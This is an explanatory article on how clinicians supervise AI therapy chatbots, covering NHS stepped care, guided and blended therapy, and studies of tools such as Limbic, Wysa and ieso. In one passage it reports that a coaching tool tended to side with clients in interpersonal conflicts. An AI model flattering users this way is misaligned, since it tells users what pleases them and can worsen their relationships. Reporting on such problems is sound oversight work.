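# Clinician supervision of AI therapy tools and its limits at scale

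## What it means for a clinician to supervise an AI therapy tool

AI therapy tools are programs that converse with people, by text or voice, to treat mental health problems or support people who have them. Some people use these tools on their own. Others use them alongside treatment by a psychologist, psychiatrist, social worker or counsellor, and a service may then call the tool supervised. The term comes from therapist training, where it means fairly specifically that an experienced clinician follows a trainee's cases, corrects the work and takes responsibility for it. Only part of that meaning applies to software, and services that call their tools supervised can differ widely in what their clinicians read and what they can do about it.

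### From scripts to open conversation

Joseph Weizenbaum wrote the first chatbot, ELIZA, in 1966 and made it imitate a Rogerian therapist, who mostly reflects a client's own words back. Later therapy chatbots used scripts written in advance. Rule-based tools use the user's answer to select the next branch of a dialogue, and retrieval-based tools pick the best match from a library of replies. A common exercise comes from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which works on the habits of thought and behaviour that keep a problem going. The user types in an upsetting thought, lists the evidence for and against it, and writes a fairer version.

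A clinician can read all of such a script before any patient does. In *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues (2026) say this predictability is the main reason researchers paid little attention to the safety of the older tools. It also lets some apps run without a supervisor. *Conversational AI should fill the white space in mental health care* (2026) gives the examples of Rejoyn, for symptoms of major depression, and reSET-O, for opioid use disorder. A clinician prescribes the app, and the patient then works through a fixed protocol largely without clinical monitoring.

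A large language model, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, generates each reply as it is needed, so it can respond to messages that no scriptwriter foresaw, but nobody can read its replies in advance. Developers try to limit what it might say. Among the 21 generative chatbots that Olisaeloka and colleagues reviewed, twelve had extra training on selected material such as counselling dialogues, and nine ran on written instructions that fixed the tool's role, tone or order of questions. The generative version of Woebot had the most extensive safeguards. A filter screened each user message, a search step looked for an answer in the company's own library, the language model supplied what the library lacked, and further classifiers checked the reply for hate, sexual violence and self-harm before the user saw it. HopeBot had far fewer safeguards, mainly instructions that kept a general-purpose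 model to a depression questionnaire. It answered simulated suicidal messages with generic reassurance instead of directions to emergency care.

Human monitoring was less common than technical safeguards. The review names seven tools that had some form of it, ranging from clinicians supervising every reply to a research team staying in touch with participants. Most of the other studies reported no human monitoring while people used the tool.

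### How a clinician supervises a trainee

*Guidelines for Clinical Supervision in Health Service Psychology* (Goodyear, 2015) presents the definition that the American Psychological Association (APA) adopted in 2014, which describes supervision as a collaborative relationship that extends over time and includes evaluation. The supervisor works to improve the trainee's competence, but also monitors the quality of care, protects the public and keeps unsuitable people out of the profession. The patient's welfare comes before the trainee's education. The revised guidelines (APA, 2025) treat supervision as a separate competence that requires dedicated training, so a good therapist is not automatically qualified to supervise.

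The Association of State and Provincial Psychology Boards (ASPPB), whose members license psychologists in the United States and Canada, sets out supervisors' duties in its *Supervision Guidelines* (2020). The supervisor takes professional and legal responsibility for the trainee's work, approves the notes and reports, and steps in or stops the trainee whenever a client needs protection. The supervisor or a qualified stand-in must be reachable whenever the trainee is seeing clients. One supervisor may have at most three full-time trainees, with full time defined as 40 case hours a week, and a doctoral intern must receive supervision for at least a tenth of each working week. The supervision contract requires trainees to report every ethical, legal and professional problem in their cases.

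Supervisors therefore depend heavily on what trainees choose to tell them. According to Goodyear, self-report is the most common source of information in supervision, but memory and self-protection distort it, so errors go unmentioned. Under the APA guidelines, supervisors should preferably observe sessions live or review recordings, and choose some of the sessions themselves. But da Silva, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Supervision and Training of Psychologists* that reviewing recordings takes staff time and expertise. The accreditation rule in George Mason University's *APA Observation Standards* requires only one direct observation per evaluation period, which can be in the room, through a one-way mirror, by video link or from a recording.

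An internship under ASPPB's guidelines lasts at least 1,500 hours. At least half of that time goes to clinical and related work, and at least half of that work is face to face with clients, which makes at least 375 client hours. If the year has two evaluation periods, a supervisor who observes the minimum of one session per period sees two sessions, or about half of one per cent of those hours.

Supervision of human therapists has thus never depended on seeing all their work. There is also no firm evidence that it helps patients get better. A recent meta-analysis cited by da Silva and colleagues found a small effect on symptoms, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. Supervisors can rely on so small a sample because trainees have clinical schooling, treat a limited number of people, and can call their supervisor. Psychologists consider "metacompetence", the ability to know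 what one does not know, an essential part of competence.

### When the supervisee is software

Supervisors lose most of those supports when they oversee software. A full-time trainee has 40 case hours a week, whereas a chatbot can hold thousands of conversations at once, at any hour. ASPPB's requirement that a supervisor be reachable throughout has no obvious equivalent here, because no one person could respond to trouble in all those conversations.

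Trainees make different mistakes from one another, and a bad habit in one reaches only that trainee's patients. All users of an AI tool talk to the same model under the same instructions, so a flaw recurs wherever circumstances are similar. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes such a flaw in a coaching tool that clients of the US company Grow Therapy use between sessions. When clients talked about conflicts with other people, the tool tended to endorse the client's side. A therapist who read one client's transcripts could easily have taken this for warmth, but reviewers who compared many conversations recognised a pattern. One change to how much earlier conversation the model received reduced the problem for all users, whereas correcting a habit in ten trainees would take ten conversations, some of which might not work.

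A clinician supervising an AI tool also has no trainee to come to them with concerns, though developers can build in a substitute. TeaBot, one of the tools in the review by Olisaeloka and colleagues, withholds an answer when its classifier's confidence falls below a threshold. Such a rule covers only the kind of uncertainty its designers chose to measure, and it doesn't catch errors made with high confidence. A trainee may bring a session to supervision because they feel uneasy about it, even if they can't name what went wrong.

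In one respect, an AI therapy tool is easier to supervise than a trainee, because it leaves a verbatim record of every conversation. A trainee's account can be distorted by forgetting or embarrassment. With the tool, a clinician can open any conversation, including one that nobody thought worth mentioning, but clinicians don't have time to read them all.

A supervisor can tell a trainee what to do differently, and the trainee is accountable for doing it. But a clinician who dislikes a chatbot's reply needs an engineer to change the tool's instructions, model or alert threshold. One supervisor's work may then be split between a treating clinician who can phone the patient and a reviewer at the company who can get the tool changed but has never met the patient.

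People remain responsible for AI therapy tools because software has no licence and will not gain one. The background essay in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* argues that if conversation with a language model counts as therapy, a licensed clinician has to prescribe it, monitor whether it works and manage adverse events. Without such a clinician, the tool resembles an over-the-counter medicine. The experts who reply to the essay disagree about how long this supervision should be required. Arthur Kleinman, a psychiatrist and anthropologist, always wants a human in the loop. Hank Greely, a law professor, would drop the requirement for any use in which developers prove that the tool does at least as well alone. Nicholas Jacobson, whose team tested the chatbot Therabot with clinicians supervising its messages, thinks that no generative tool is ready to treat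 patients unsupervised, and says the main drawback of oversight is its cost.

### Four questions about any arrangement

A 2019 scheme set out four ways of delivering psychotherapy: humans only, human therapists with software analysing their sessions, "AI delivered, human supervised", and AI only. In the supervised version, the patient talks directly to the software, while a clinician either screens patients and hands over particular tasks or oversees the conversations. Its proposers found this the more appealing of the untried options, but they did not address cost, feasibility or what the oversight would involve. Defining supervision for a given service means establishing what the clinician sees, when, and how much of it, and what power they have to act on it.

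The least detailed view a clinician gets is a questionnaire score. The PHQ-9 (Patient Health Questionnaire) has nine items on symptoms of depression over the past two weeks, such as low mood, poor sleep and loss of interest. The patient rates each from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), for a total of up to 27. By convention, mild depression starts at 5, moderate at 10, moderately severe at 15 and severe at 20. The GAD-7 (Generalised Anxiety Disorder scale) works the same way for anxiety, with seven items and a maximum of 21.

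Item 9 of the PHQ-9 needs separate attention because it covers thoughts of being better off dead or of self-harm, and the total score can hide the answer. A patient who marks 3 on item 9 and 0 on everything else scores 3, which is below the threshold for mild depression, so a clinician who sees only totals will think that patient is well. Even the item 9 score can't always separate a recurring wish not to wake up from a plan for suicide, because both can produce the same answer.

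Other services give the clinician a summary of the patient's conversations, which is quick to read but useful only if it includes what matters. An alert gives even less information, telling the clinician only that the tool or its monitor has detected that someone may need a human. The full transcript includes the whole exchange but takes the longest to read.

*Artificial intelligence, the magic circle, and CBT* (2026) distinguishes three stages at which a human can step in: before delivery, when the reviewer can still change the reply; during operation, when a supervisor watches and may intervene; and afterwards, from the record. These categories can overlap in practice. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) mentions Mo, a general medical chatbot from the company Alan Health. A physician has to rate each of Mo's replies within 15 minutes, which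 is close supervision, but a patient could act on a reply before the physician rates it.

The share of conversations that software scans is easy to confuse with the share that a person reads. A company can truthfully claim to monitor every conversation even if no clinician has opened most of them.

A clinician who reviews an AI therapy tool's conversations may be able to rewrite a reply, pause a conversation, phone the patient, move the patient to more intensive treatment, switch the tool off for one patient, or have it changed for everyone. Some clinicians can do several of these things. A clinician who receives transcripts but has no time set aside and no authority to intervene can do none of them, whatever the service calls the role.

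In-the-loop review means a human examines every output, before or soon after the patient sees it. On-the-loop oversight means software monitors every conversation while humans examine flagged cases, samples and overall measures. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) list both as acceptable forms of human oversight, along with a third, human-in-command. Scult and colleagues argue for on-the-loop oversight in mental health because, they say, people who read hundreds of mostly good conversations will miss the rare bad one. Three of the five authors work for the company whose tool the paper describes.

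Outside such definitions, "human in the loop" is used loosely. *Conversational AI should fill the white space in mental health care* uses it mainly to describe the care relationship, in which a clinician or care coordinator remains responsible for the patient and for clinically important decisions. This can be true even if nobody reads any of the messages. A service that advertises a human in the loop may therefore be promising that someone checks every reply, or only that each patient has a clinician.

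Most supervision that falls between those two promises takes one of four forms. In stepped care, patients start with the least intensive treatment likely to help and move up if they do not improve. Guided therapy pairs a digital self-help programme with brief, regular contact from a clinician or coach. Blended therapy combines ordinary sessions with a digital tool for the time between them. In the other two forms, patients use a chatbot, and clinicians read either every message or only what software selects for them. The table shows the typical form of each, though individual services vary.

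| Arrangement | What the clinician sees | When | How much | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stepped care | PHQ-9 and GAD-7 scores, including item 9 | Afterwards, at set intervals | A few numbers for each patient on the caseload, rarely any conversation | Contact the patient; move the patient to a more or less intensive treatment |
| Guided or blended therapy | Progress through the programme, completed exercises, the patient's messages, scores | Afterwards, at regular check-ins or before the next session | Selected work from every patient | Give feedback; change the exercises; take up a problem in the session |
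| Full message review | Complete transcripts | Before delivery, or soon after | Every message | Block or correct a reply; contact the patient |
| Monitored chatbot | Alerts, flagged transcripts, a sample of the rest, overall quality measures | Software scans live; clinicians mostly read afterwards | All conversations by software, a small share by people | Contact the patient; restrict or switch off the tool; have it changed for all users |

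## Stepped care: supervising a caseload by its scores

In stepped care, a supervising clinician monitors most patients by their questionnaire scores and rarely observes a session. England's NHS Talking Therapies programme, known until 2023 as Improving Access to Psychological Therapies, has treated depression and anxiety this way since 2008. According to NHS England's *NHS Talking Therapies for anxiety and depression Manual* (2018), last updated in March 2024, the programme saw 1.24 million people in 2022–23, and more than 664,000 of them had a course of treatment. NHS England plans to reach 915,000 courses a year by 2028/29. Human practitioners deliver or support the treatment, but chatbots now handle some referrals, and researchers have tested one with people on a waiting list.

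### From assessment to discharge

The national training manual for supervisors, *Reach Out* (Richards, Chellingsworth and colleagues, 2010), calls the rule for where patients start "least burden" and the rule for moving them up "self-correction".

Care begins with an assessment by a trained clinician, who agrees with the patient on the main problem and picks a starting level. People with post-traumatic stress disorder, social anxiety disorder or more severe depression go straight to high-intensity therapy, which usually means 12 to 20 sessions with a fully trained therapist. Many others start with a psychological wellbeing practitioner, whose training is much shorter. The practitioner coaches the patient through self-help material based on CBT, often by phone. These low-intensity treatments usually last five to eight sessions.

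NHS Talking Therapies patients fill in the PHQ-9, the GAD-7 and a measure of everyday functioning at every session. Some anxiety disorders have their own questionnaire, which replaces the GAD-7 when the service assesses recovery. A patient counts as a clinical case with a PHQ-9 score of 10 or more, or a GAD-7 score of 8 or more. Because scores fluctuate by chance, the service treats a change as reliable only if it reaches 6 points on the PHQ-9 or 4 on the GAD-7. To "reliably recover", a patient must start as a clinical case, improve by a reliable amount and finish below both cut-offs.

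A patient might start low-intensity treatment with 16 on the PHQ-9 and 12 on the GAD-7, and finish with 11 and 7. The 5-point fall in the anxiety score is large enough to count as reliable improvement. But 11 on the PHQ-9 is still above the cut-off. Under NHS England's rule, anyone who remains a clinical case after low-intensity treatment should get at least one full course of high-intensity therapy in the same episode of care. Scheduled reviews can also move a patient down a level or out of the service. A patient who falls below the cut-off should still learn how to prevent a relapse before being discharged.

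### One hour a week for a whole caseload

Richards and colleagues expected each low-intensity practitioner to complete treatment with about 250 patients a year. NHS England now recommends 18 to 20 hours of attended appointments a week for a full-time practitioner and advises against more. Practitioners get at least an hour of skills supervision every fortnight, in groups of up to 12, and an hour of individual case-management supervision every week. Over 45 working weeks, a practitioner with 250 patients would have about 11 minutes of case-management supervision per patient for the whole course of treatment.

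With so little time, the choice of cases matters a great deal. Under the *Reach Out* rules, the practitioner must bring:

- every new patient
- every patient on the caseload at least once every four weeks
- anyone whose risk level is above a set threshold
- anyone with high scores, ordinarily 15 or more on the PHQ-9 or GAD-7
- anyone who is overdue for an appointment or has had no recent contact
- anyone the practitioner wants help with.

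The practitioner opens with the size of the caseload and the number of patients in each category, then goes through the cases. For a new patient, the practitioner presents the main problem, risk, scores, past treatment and plan. For a patient who has stopped attending, the practitioner also reports how often, and at what times of day, they have tried to make contact. The supervisor then records the agreed plan and signs it.

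Trainees practise on at least 20 invented cases, of which 10 to 12 need discussion. An hour would allow five or six minutes for each of those. Examiners give partial credit to trainees who overlook up to a fifth of the cases they should have picked. Richards and colleagues would rather have software select the cases, which they consider by far the safest method.

These rules are still in use, at least in training. The University of Sheffield's *PWP Supervisor's Handbook* (2023) includes them as an appendix. The interval between reviews varies somewhat. Norwich Medical School expects supervisors to review all cases within two to four weeks, while NHS England allows "several weeks".

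With fixed rules, supervisors rely less on what practitioners choose to report than in traditional supervision. A patient with a PHQ-9 score of 18 comes up for discussion whether or not the practitioner wants to raise the case. Listening to every session of one full-time practitioner would take a supervisor 18 to 20 hours a week, whereas scores have the same format for every patient and take minutes to sort. NHS England still expects supervisors to observe some sessions, live or recorded, because scores can't show how well someone delivers a treatment.

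There is some evidence that this helps patients. Richards and colleagues cite a 2006 analysis of depression trials in which programmes with regular, scheduled supervision had better results. But that analysis compared whole programmes, and those that scheduled supervision may also have been better organised in other ways.

### The psychiatrist and the registry

The English method grew partly out of American work. Richards and colleagues credit Wayne Katon and Greg Simon of the University of Washington, who helped develop collaborative care for depression. In this model, a care manager, often a nurse or social worker, keeps in touch with depressed patients at a family doctor's clinic and enters their scores in a registry, which lists everyone in treatment with their first and latest scores and the date of the last contact. Once a week the care manager and a psychiatrist review the registry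 for patients who have not improved or have lost touch. The psychiatrist, who never meets most of these patients, suggests a change, such as a higher dose or a different therapy, and the family doctor decides whether to prescribe it.

American programmes commonly plan for 50 to 80 patients per full-time care manager and two or three hours of a psychiatrist's time a week, though both figures depend on how ill the patients are. That averages one and a half to four minutes of psychiatrist time per patient per week. In a typical week, the psychiatrist spends that time discussing a few patients properly and doesn't discuss most of the others.

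An English case-management supervisor and a collaborative-care psychiatrist therefore do similar jobs. Both rely on someone who talks to the patient regularly and can add information that isn't in the scores. A service that replaced the care manager with a chatbot could keep the registry and the weekly supervision hour, but the supervisor would no longer have a colleague to ask about the patients.

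### Whether patients actually move up

Self-correction works only if services act on the scores. Thew, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Blending low- and high-intensity cognitive–behavioural therapy in NHS Talking Therapies*, compiled records from four services on 9,540 people who had started one-to-one low-intensity treatment, of whom 2,934 (31%) went on to have at least one high-intensity session. The records exclude post-traumatic stress, social anxiety and generalised anxiety disorders.

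This figure alone doesn't show how many people should have moved up, because it doesn't separate those who had recovered from those who had not. Across the whole programme, about half of treated patients recover. If half of the 9,540 had also recovered at the first level, the 2,934 who moved up would be about three in five of the rest. On that rough guess, more than 1,800 people neither recovered nor got the more intensive treatment, though some of them will have dropped out or turned it down.

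Moving up a level is also hard on patients, who usually have to start again with a new therapist, often after another wait. Thew and colleagues tried an alternative in which ten therapists trained at both levels treated 43 patients and changed the intensity as needed. Treatment took 148 days on average, against 269 for similar patients who had gone through the two levels in turn. The reliable recovery rate was 54.1%, against 44.7% for the comparison patients, but the difference could easily be due to chance in so small a group.

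NHS England reports that services that step up a larger share of patients who have not recovered also have higher overall recovery rates. Well-run services probably do many things better, so stepping up may explain only part of the difference. Practitioners also don't always make full use of the scores they collect. *Using routine outcome measures as clinical process tools* (Faija, 2022) studied low-intensity treatment by phone and concluded that practitioners could do more to connect scores with treatment decisions during the session.

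### What the scores leave out

Before NHS Talking Therapies, most services measured symptoms only at the beginning and end of treatment, so patients who left early had no final score. Those patients had tended to do worse, so services overestimated their own results. Because NHS Talking Therapies uses a questionnaire at every session, it has outcome data for 98.5% of people who have a course of treatment. For someone who drops out, though, the "outcome" is the score from the last session they attended, which doesn't show what happened afterwards. The overdue-patient rule is the only rule that prompts anyone to find out.

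A score can also improve for the wrong reasons. NHS England gives the example of a patient with post-traumatic stress who reports fewer intrusive memories, perhaps only because they are avoiding more reminders of the trauma. In a trial of treatment for social anxiety, most patients had recovered on the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 by the halfway point, but their social anxiety and disability improved markedly only with the full course. A supervisor who saw only these two general scores might have discharged them too early.

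The high-score rule also has a gap. A patient whose PHQ-9 score rises from 6 to 14 has worsened by more than the 6 points that count as reliable change, but is still below the 15 that triggers a discussion. Unless the practitioner raises the case, it may not be discussed until its scheduled review, up to four weeks later.

A reassuring score can do the most damage when the risk is suicide. NHS England warns that standard risk questions, including item 9 of the PHQ-9, predict very poorly when used alone. Among people who died by suicide while in contact with mental health services, clinicians had rated four out of five as "low risk" at the last contact. NHS England therefore wants a safety plan for every patient and tells clinicians not to sort people into low, medium and high risk. This advice is hard to reconcile with a supervision rule based on a risk threshold. The rule is still a good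 reason to discuss anyone above the threshold, but supervisors can't assume that everyone below it is safe.

Some harms would not appear on any of these questionnaires. The coaching tool described earlier, which tended to take the client's side in arguments, might leave people feeling better after each conversation while their relationships got worse. The functioning questionnaire asks about family life, but the supervisor couldn't tell from a worse answer that the tool was involved. Few studies of low-intensity CBT report even the harm that questionnaires can measure. In a systematic review of 44 studies, only seven reported how many patients deteriorated, with rates between 0% and 6%.

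Scores also don't help much between appointments. Patients increasingly fill in questionnaires online before a session, and NHS England expects services to act on a worrying answer even if the patient misses the session. But patients with no appointment often have no questionnaire to fill in. Services are supposed to review any open case that has gone more than three months without clinical contact, which is a long time for someone who is getting worse.

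### Chatbots at referral and on the waiting list

Limbic Access is a chatbot on the websites of NHS Talking Therapies services. It checks that visitors are eligible, takes the details needed for a referral, and then invites them to describe their problem and complete the PHQ-9, the GAD-7 and other screening questions. About 97% agree. The answers go into the patient's record before the assessment, which a clinician still carries out.

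*Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency* (Rollwage, 2023) compared 21,568 patients who came through the chatbot with 43,294 who came by other routes, such as a phone call, web form or family doctor. Between November 2021 and August 2022, all of them used one of nine services run by the same provider.

| Outcome | Limbic Access | Other routes |
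|---|---|---|
| Length of clinician's assessment | 41.6 minutes | 54.4 minutes |
| Wait from referral to assessment | 15.2 days | 17.4 days |
| Wait from referral to first treatment session | 75.6 days | 80.6 days |
| Dropped out | 21.9% | 26.7% |
| Changed treatment level | 5.8% | 10.5% |
| Reliably recovered | 58% | 27.4% |

The shorter assessments are the most believable result, since a clinician who already has the scores doesn't need to collect them. If the chatbot caused the whole difference, it saved about 4,500 clinician hours in ten months.

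The recovery figures are much harder to accept. Patients chose their own route, and those who used the chatbot were somewhat less ill. Rollwage adjusted for severity only by each patient's assigned treatment level and had no individual demographic data for the comparison group. That group's recovery rate was also far below the national figure of about one in two. Even among the few chatbot users who skipped the clinical questions, 46.9% recovered, so differences between the people who chose the chatbot and those who didn't probably explain much of the gap. Rollwage responds that, in a separate study, services with the chatbot improved overall compared with similar services without it, which self-selection within a service would not explain. Seven of the paper's eight authors hold shares in Limbic.

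Rollwage also takes the lower rate of level changes as a sign that patients started at the right level. The lower rate could equally mean that fewer people who needed more treatment got it. In the comparison group, nearly three quarters of patients did not reliably recover, yet only about one in ten changed level. Some of those who did not recover will have started at the top level, so could not have moved up. None of the study's six outcomes measured whether the chatbot missed people at risk.

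Patients in both groups waited about eleven weeks from referral to first treatment, with few appointments and therefore few scores in that time. An NHS trust in London tested whether Wysa, a chatbot for depression and anxiety, could help people during this wait. Researchers screened 2,161 patients and invited 625. Only 99 consented, and 76 entered the trial, which randomly assigned two patients to Wysa for every one in the control group. After 12 weeks, depression scores had changed by an average of 2.62 points with Wysa and 2.59 without it. Participants found the app easy to use, but its limited conversation put some of them off.

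The results, published in March 2026, therefore give no evidence that Wysa treats depression, although the trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit. The secondary outcomes, which included safety, were also similar in the two groups. This is weak evidence that Wysa is safe, because a trial with 76 people could easily miss a serious harm that affects one user in thirty. The researchers also had no final score for 30 of the 76 participants, who were lost to follow-up.

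## Guided and blended therapy: how much clinician time each patient takes

Guided therapy delivers most of the treatment through a digital programme, while blended therapy keeps the ordinary sessions. In both, clinicians learn far more about each patient than a stepped-care supervisor can from a list of scores. Most research on how much time this takes covers programmes without a chatbot, but a few recent studies cover programmes with one.

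### What the clinician does

*Therapists' time allocation in guided digital mental health interventions* (Brunner, Støme and Kenter, 2026) describes a typical guided service, eTreatment Bergen in Norway. A therapist interviews each new patient, makes a diagnosis and chooses a programme, for example for depression, social anxiety or adult ADHD. The patient then works through about one module a week, reading the material and completing assignments. At least once a week, the therapist reads the patient's assignments and messages and writes back. The therapist interviews the patient again halfway through and at the end.

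Therapists can write thousands of words to each patient in guided therapy. *What therapists do during guidance in individually tailored internet-based cognitive behavioral therapy* (Aminoff, Bielinski and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,055 messages that six therapists sent to 62 people with depressive symptoms, or about 17 per person. In *Guided versus unguided internet-administered emotational awareness and expression therapy (I-EAET) for patients* (2026), a trial for people with persistent physical symptoms, therapists sent nearly as many messages per patient. These averaged 244 words each, or about 3,900 words per patient in total. Patients wrote back about 1,600 words, not counting their homework. Some other programmes rely more on a weekly phone call of 10 to 15 minutes.

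In blended therapy, the clinician can use the patient's work in the tool in the next session. One protocol for depression combined ten face-to-face sessions with nine online ones, and the therapist gave feedback every week.

### How many minutes each patient takes

Brunner and colleagues found 54 studies that reported how long clinicians spent on each patient. The mean was 215 minutes for a whole course of treatment, or about 20 minutes a week over an average of 10.6 weeks. The median was 147 minutes, lower than the mean because a few programmes took much more time. A standard course of individual CBT takes 450 to 900 minutes of sessions.

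The least therapist time per patient was 46 minutes, for a three-week programme for post-traumatic stress. The most was 1,198 minutes, or about 20 hours, in a Dutch service that blended online modules with an average of 24.5 face-to-face sessions. Therapists there had little guidance on how to combine the two and treated the modules as an extra. The depression protocol with ten face-to-face sessions took 840 minutes, about as long as ordinary therapy. Blending saves time only when the tool replaces part of the session. An American programme from 2005 halved therapist time by cutting most sessions to 25 minutes and having patients spend the next 20 to 30 minutes at a computer.

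These figures also depend on what the researchers counted. In 48 of the 54 studies, they counted only direct work with the patient, such as messages, calls and progress checks on the platform, and sometimes the diagnostic interview. Few measured the time clinicians spent on medical records, referrals, conversations with colleagues or their own supervision.

To find out how much therapist time the published studies leave out, Brunner and colleagues asked nine Bergen therapists to log their time on 95 patients during a typical week. The therapists spent 55 minutes on each patient, less than 15 of them on the treatment platform. Over a 12-week programme, this would come to about 11 hours per patient. The platform work alone would come to 175 minutes, in line with the published studies, so Bergen's therapists don't seem unusually slow. Their total is higher mainly because they counted more of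 their work.

Six of the therapists then logged their off-platform work in more detail for three hours. They spent 30% of that time on interviews, 30% on medical records, and the rest on meetings and exchanging information. If those shares hold for the whole week, records, meetings and information exchange take about 28 minutes per patient per week, roughly as much as the platform work and interviews combined.

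Bergen's figures come from one service in one week, and nearly a third of its patients were in the ADHD programme. Therapists who work face to face also keep records and go to meetings, so adding the same overhead to both kinds of therapy is fairer than comparing Bergen's 11 hours with the session time of ordinary CBT. Guided therapy takes 215 minutes of contact time, 68% less than the 675 minutes in the middle of the range for ordinary CBT. Adding Bergen's overhead of 28 minutes a week for 12 weeks to each reduces the saving to about 45%. That is still large, but a service that planned its staffing on platform time alone would hire about a quarter of the therapists it needed.

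### What the guidance achieves

Guided programmes generally do slightly better than unguided ones. *Providing Human Support for the Use of Digital Mental Health Interventions* (Werntz, Amado and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 31 meta-analyses that compared the two. Of their 45 effect sizes, 22 significantly favoured human support, four favoured programmes without it, and 19 showed no clear difference. Support seemed to help most when people had worse symptoms. Whether the supporter had clinical training made no consistent difference.

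*Self‐Guided Psychological Interventions for the Treatment and Prevention of Eating Disorders* (2025) pooled ten trials that directly compared guided with unguided self-help, and found an advantage for guidance of 0.26 (Hedges' *g*). Hedges' *g*, the usual measure of effect size in this field, is the difference between two groups in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is moderate. At 0.26, about 60% of guided patients do better than the average unguided patient.

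There is much more evidence on depression, and it shows that the type of support matters. Across 141 randomised trials of internet-based CBT with about 32,000 participants, individual feedback from a therapist had an effect of 0.42 compared with usual care. Brief, fairly standard feedback had an effect of 0.31, automated feedback with no human support 0.30, and technical help alone 0.15. The effect of technical help could be due to chance, as could the difference between individual therapist feedback and automated feedback.

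Contact before treatment may matter as much as support during it. In 104 of these trials, someone assessed or spoke to participants before they started, and the level of support made no significant difference. In the trials without such contact, therapist feedback beat the other kinds of support by 0.32 to 0.68. But there were only 38 trials without contact, and they also differed from the others in other ways.

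The usual explanation for the benefit of guidance is supportive accountability, the theory that people keep going with a programme when they have to answer to a coach they see as trustworthy, kind and competent. Under this theory, the coach doesn't need to deliver therapy. In the depression trials, support from coaches who only encouraged people had the lowest dropout rates of any kind of support. But these people's symptoms improved less than those of people who received feedback from a therapist, so accountability can't be the whole explanation.

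In a Finnish trial, *Scheduled telephone support in internet-delivered cognitive behavioral therapy for depression*, Pihlaja, Lipsanen and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 patients to internet CBT with or without scheduled phone calls. More of the patients who got calls finished the programme, but their depression improved no more than the other patients' did. In the team's earlier trial, with patients at risk of dropping out, the calls also improved symptoms. Accountability may therefore help recovery mainly among people who would otherwise quit.

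Guidance doesn't always improve adherence, either. In the trial for persistent physical symptoms, guided patients handed in an average of 7.5 homework assignments and unguided patients 6.8, a difference that could be due to chance. Five guided and eight unguided patients had a 50% increase in symptoms, but the trial was too small to show whether guidance prevents such increases.

If guidance helps mainly by holding patients accountable, the guide only has to notice whether the patient is keeping up. The guide can do that by checking a progress bar, without reading anything the patient has written.

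### The ieso anxiety programme

The British company ieso Digital Health, which provides typed CBT for NHS Talking Therapies, has tested a programme built largely on this principle. *Combining Artificial Intelligence and Human Support in Mental Health* (Palmer, Marshall and colleagues, 2025) reports on 299 adults with generalised anxiety who were given the programme for up to nine weeks. A conversational agent led them through six modules of videos, worksheets and text conversations. Clinicians wrote the content in advance, and AI models interpreted what users typed and selected the response. The software generated new text only in specific places.

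Each participant first had a typed assessment with a clinician, who excluded anyone at significant risk of harm and anyone with a PHQ-9 score of 16 or more. Research coordinators then phoned every participant every two weeks and sent weekly reminders to those who fell behind. Participants could ask to see a clinician at any time and were offered a final appointment.

Palmer and colleagues matched participants with past NHS patients of similar age, physical health and symptom scores, and did not randomise anyone. One comparison group was waiting for treatment, another had face-to-face CBT, and the third had CBT by typed chat with a human therapist.

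| Average fall in GAD-7 score | ieso programme | Face-to-face CBT | Typed CBT | Waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those who completed enough treatment | 7.4 | 6.4 | 7.5 | 1.9 |
| Everyone who started | 5.4 | 6.0 | 6.6 | 1.9 |

Palmer and colleagues decided in advance to count the programme as no worse than human therapy if they could rule out a shortfall of 1.8 points or more. It passed this test against face-to-face CBT in both analyses. Against typed CBT, it passed among completers but narrowly failed among everyone who started. The second row is more useful for a service planning to offer the programme, because only 169 of the 299 participants completed enough of it to be included in the first. Anxiety scores had not risen again a month later. The participants had volunteered for a study of an app and could earn up to £60 in vouchers, so they may have been more willing to persist than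 ordinary patients.

Clinicians spent an average of 97 minutes in sessions with each participant. Palmer and colleagues put this at about a quarter of the time for a typical British course of treatment, and an eighth of the global average. All but five of those minutes came before or after the programme. The first assessment took 66 minutes, and final appointments averaged 26 minutes across all participants. Only 46 people saw a clinician during the programme.

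The coordinators therefore provided most of the human contact during treatment. The 97 minutes exclude their calls, as well as any time clinicians spent on notes or on reviewing warning signs outside a session. Bergen's figures suggest such notes and reviews can take substantial time.

The study recorded no serious adverse events among its 299 participants, so the true rate is probably below one in a hundred, at least among people a clinician has already screened for risk. Seven participants had ten software problems between them, mostly technical faults or trouble getting the agent to understand them, and one of the seven withdrew as a result.

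### Limbic Care, with and without a therapist

Limbic, which makes the referral chatbot used by NHS Talking Therapies, also makes Limbic Care, an app for practising CBT between sessions. A therapist assigns an exercise, and a chatbot helps the patient apply it to one of their own problems. The version in the first study ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.

In *Generative AI–Enabled Therapy Support Tool for Improved Clinical Outcomes and Patient Engagement*, Habicht, Dina and colleagues (2025) followed 244 patients in 11 CBT groups at five NHS services. All could attend the same group sessions. For the exercises between sessions, 150 chose the generative AI app and 94 used ordinary worksheets. The dropout rate was 23 percentage points lower among app users, and their reliable recovery rate was 21 points higher.

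Patients chose whether to download the app, so those who did may have been more motivated. Habicht and colleagues adjusted for symptom scores, gender and sexual orientation, but had no measure of motivation. They also found that patients who completed more exercises in the app attended more therapy sessions. This correlation would appear even if the app did nothing, because patients who leave therapy early have less reason to keep using it. Use fell quickly, from 79% of the app group in the first week to 19% in the sixth. Limbic employed four of the seven authors and paid two others as consultants.

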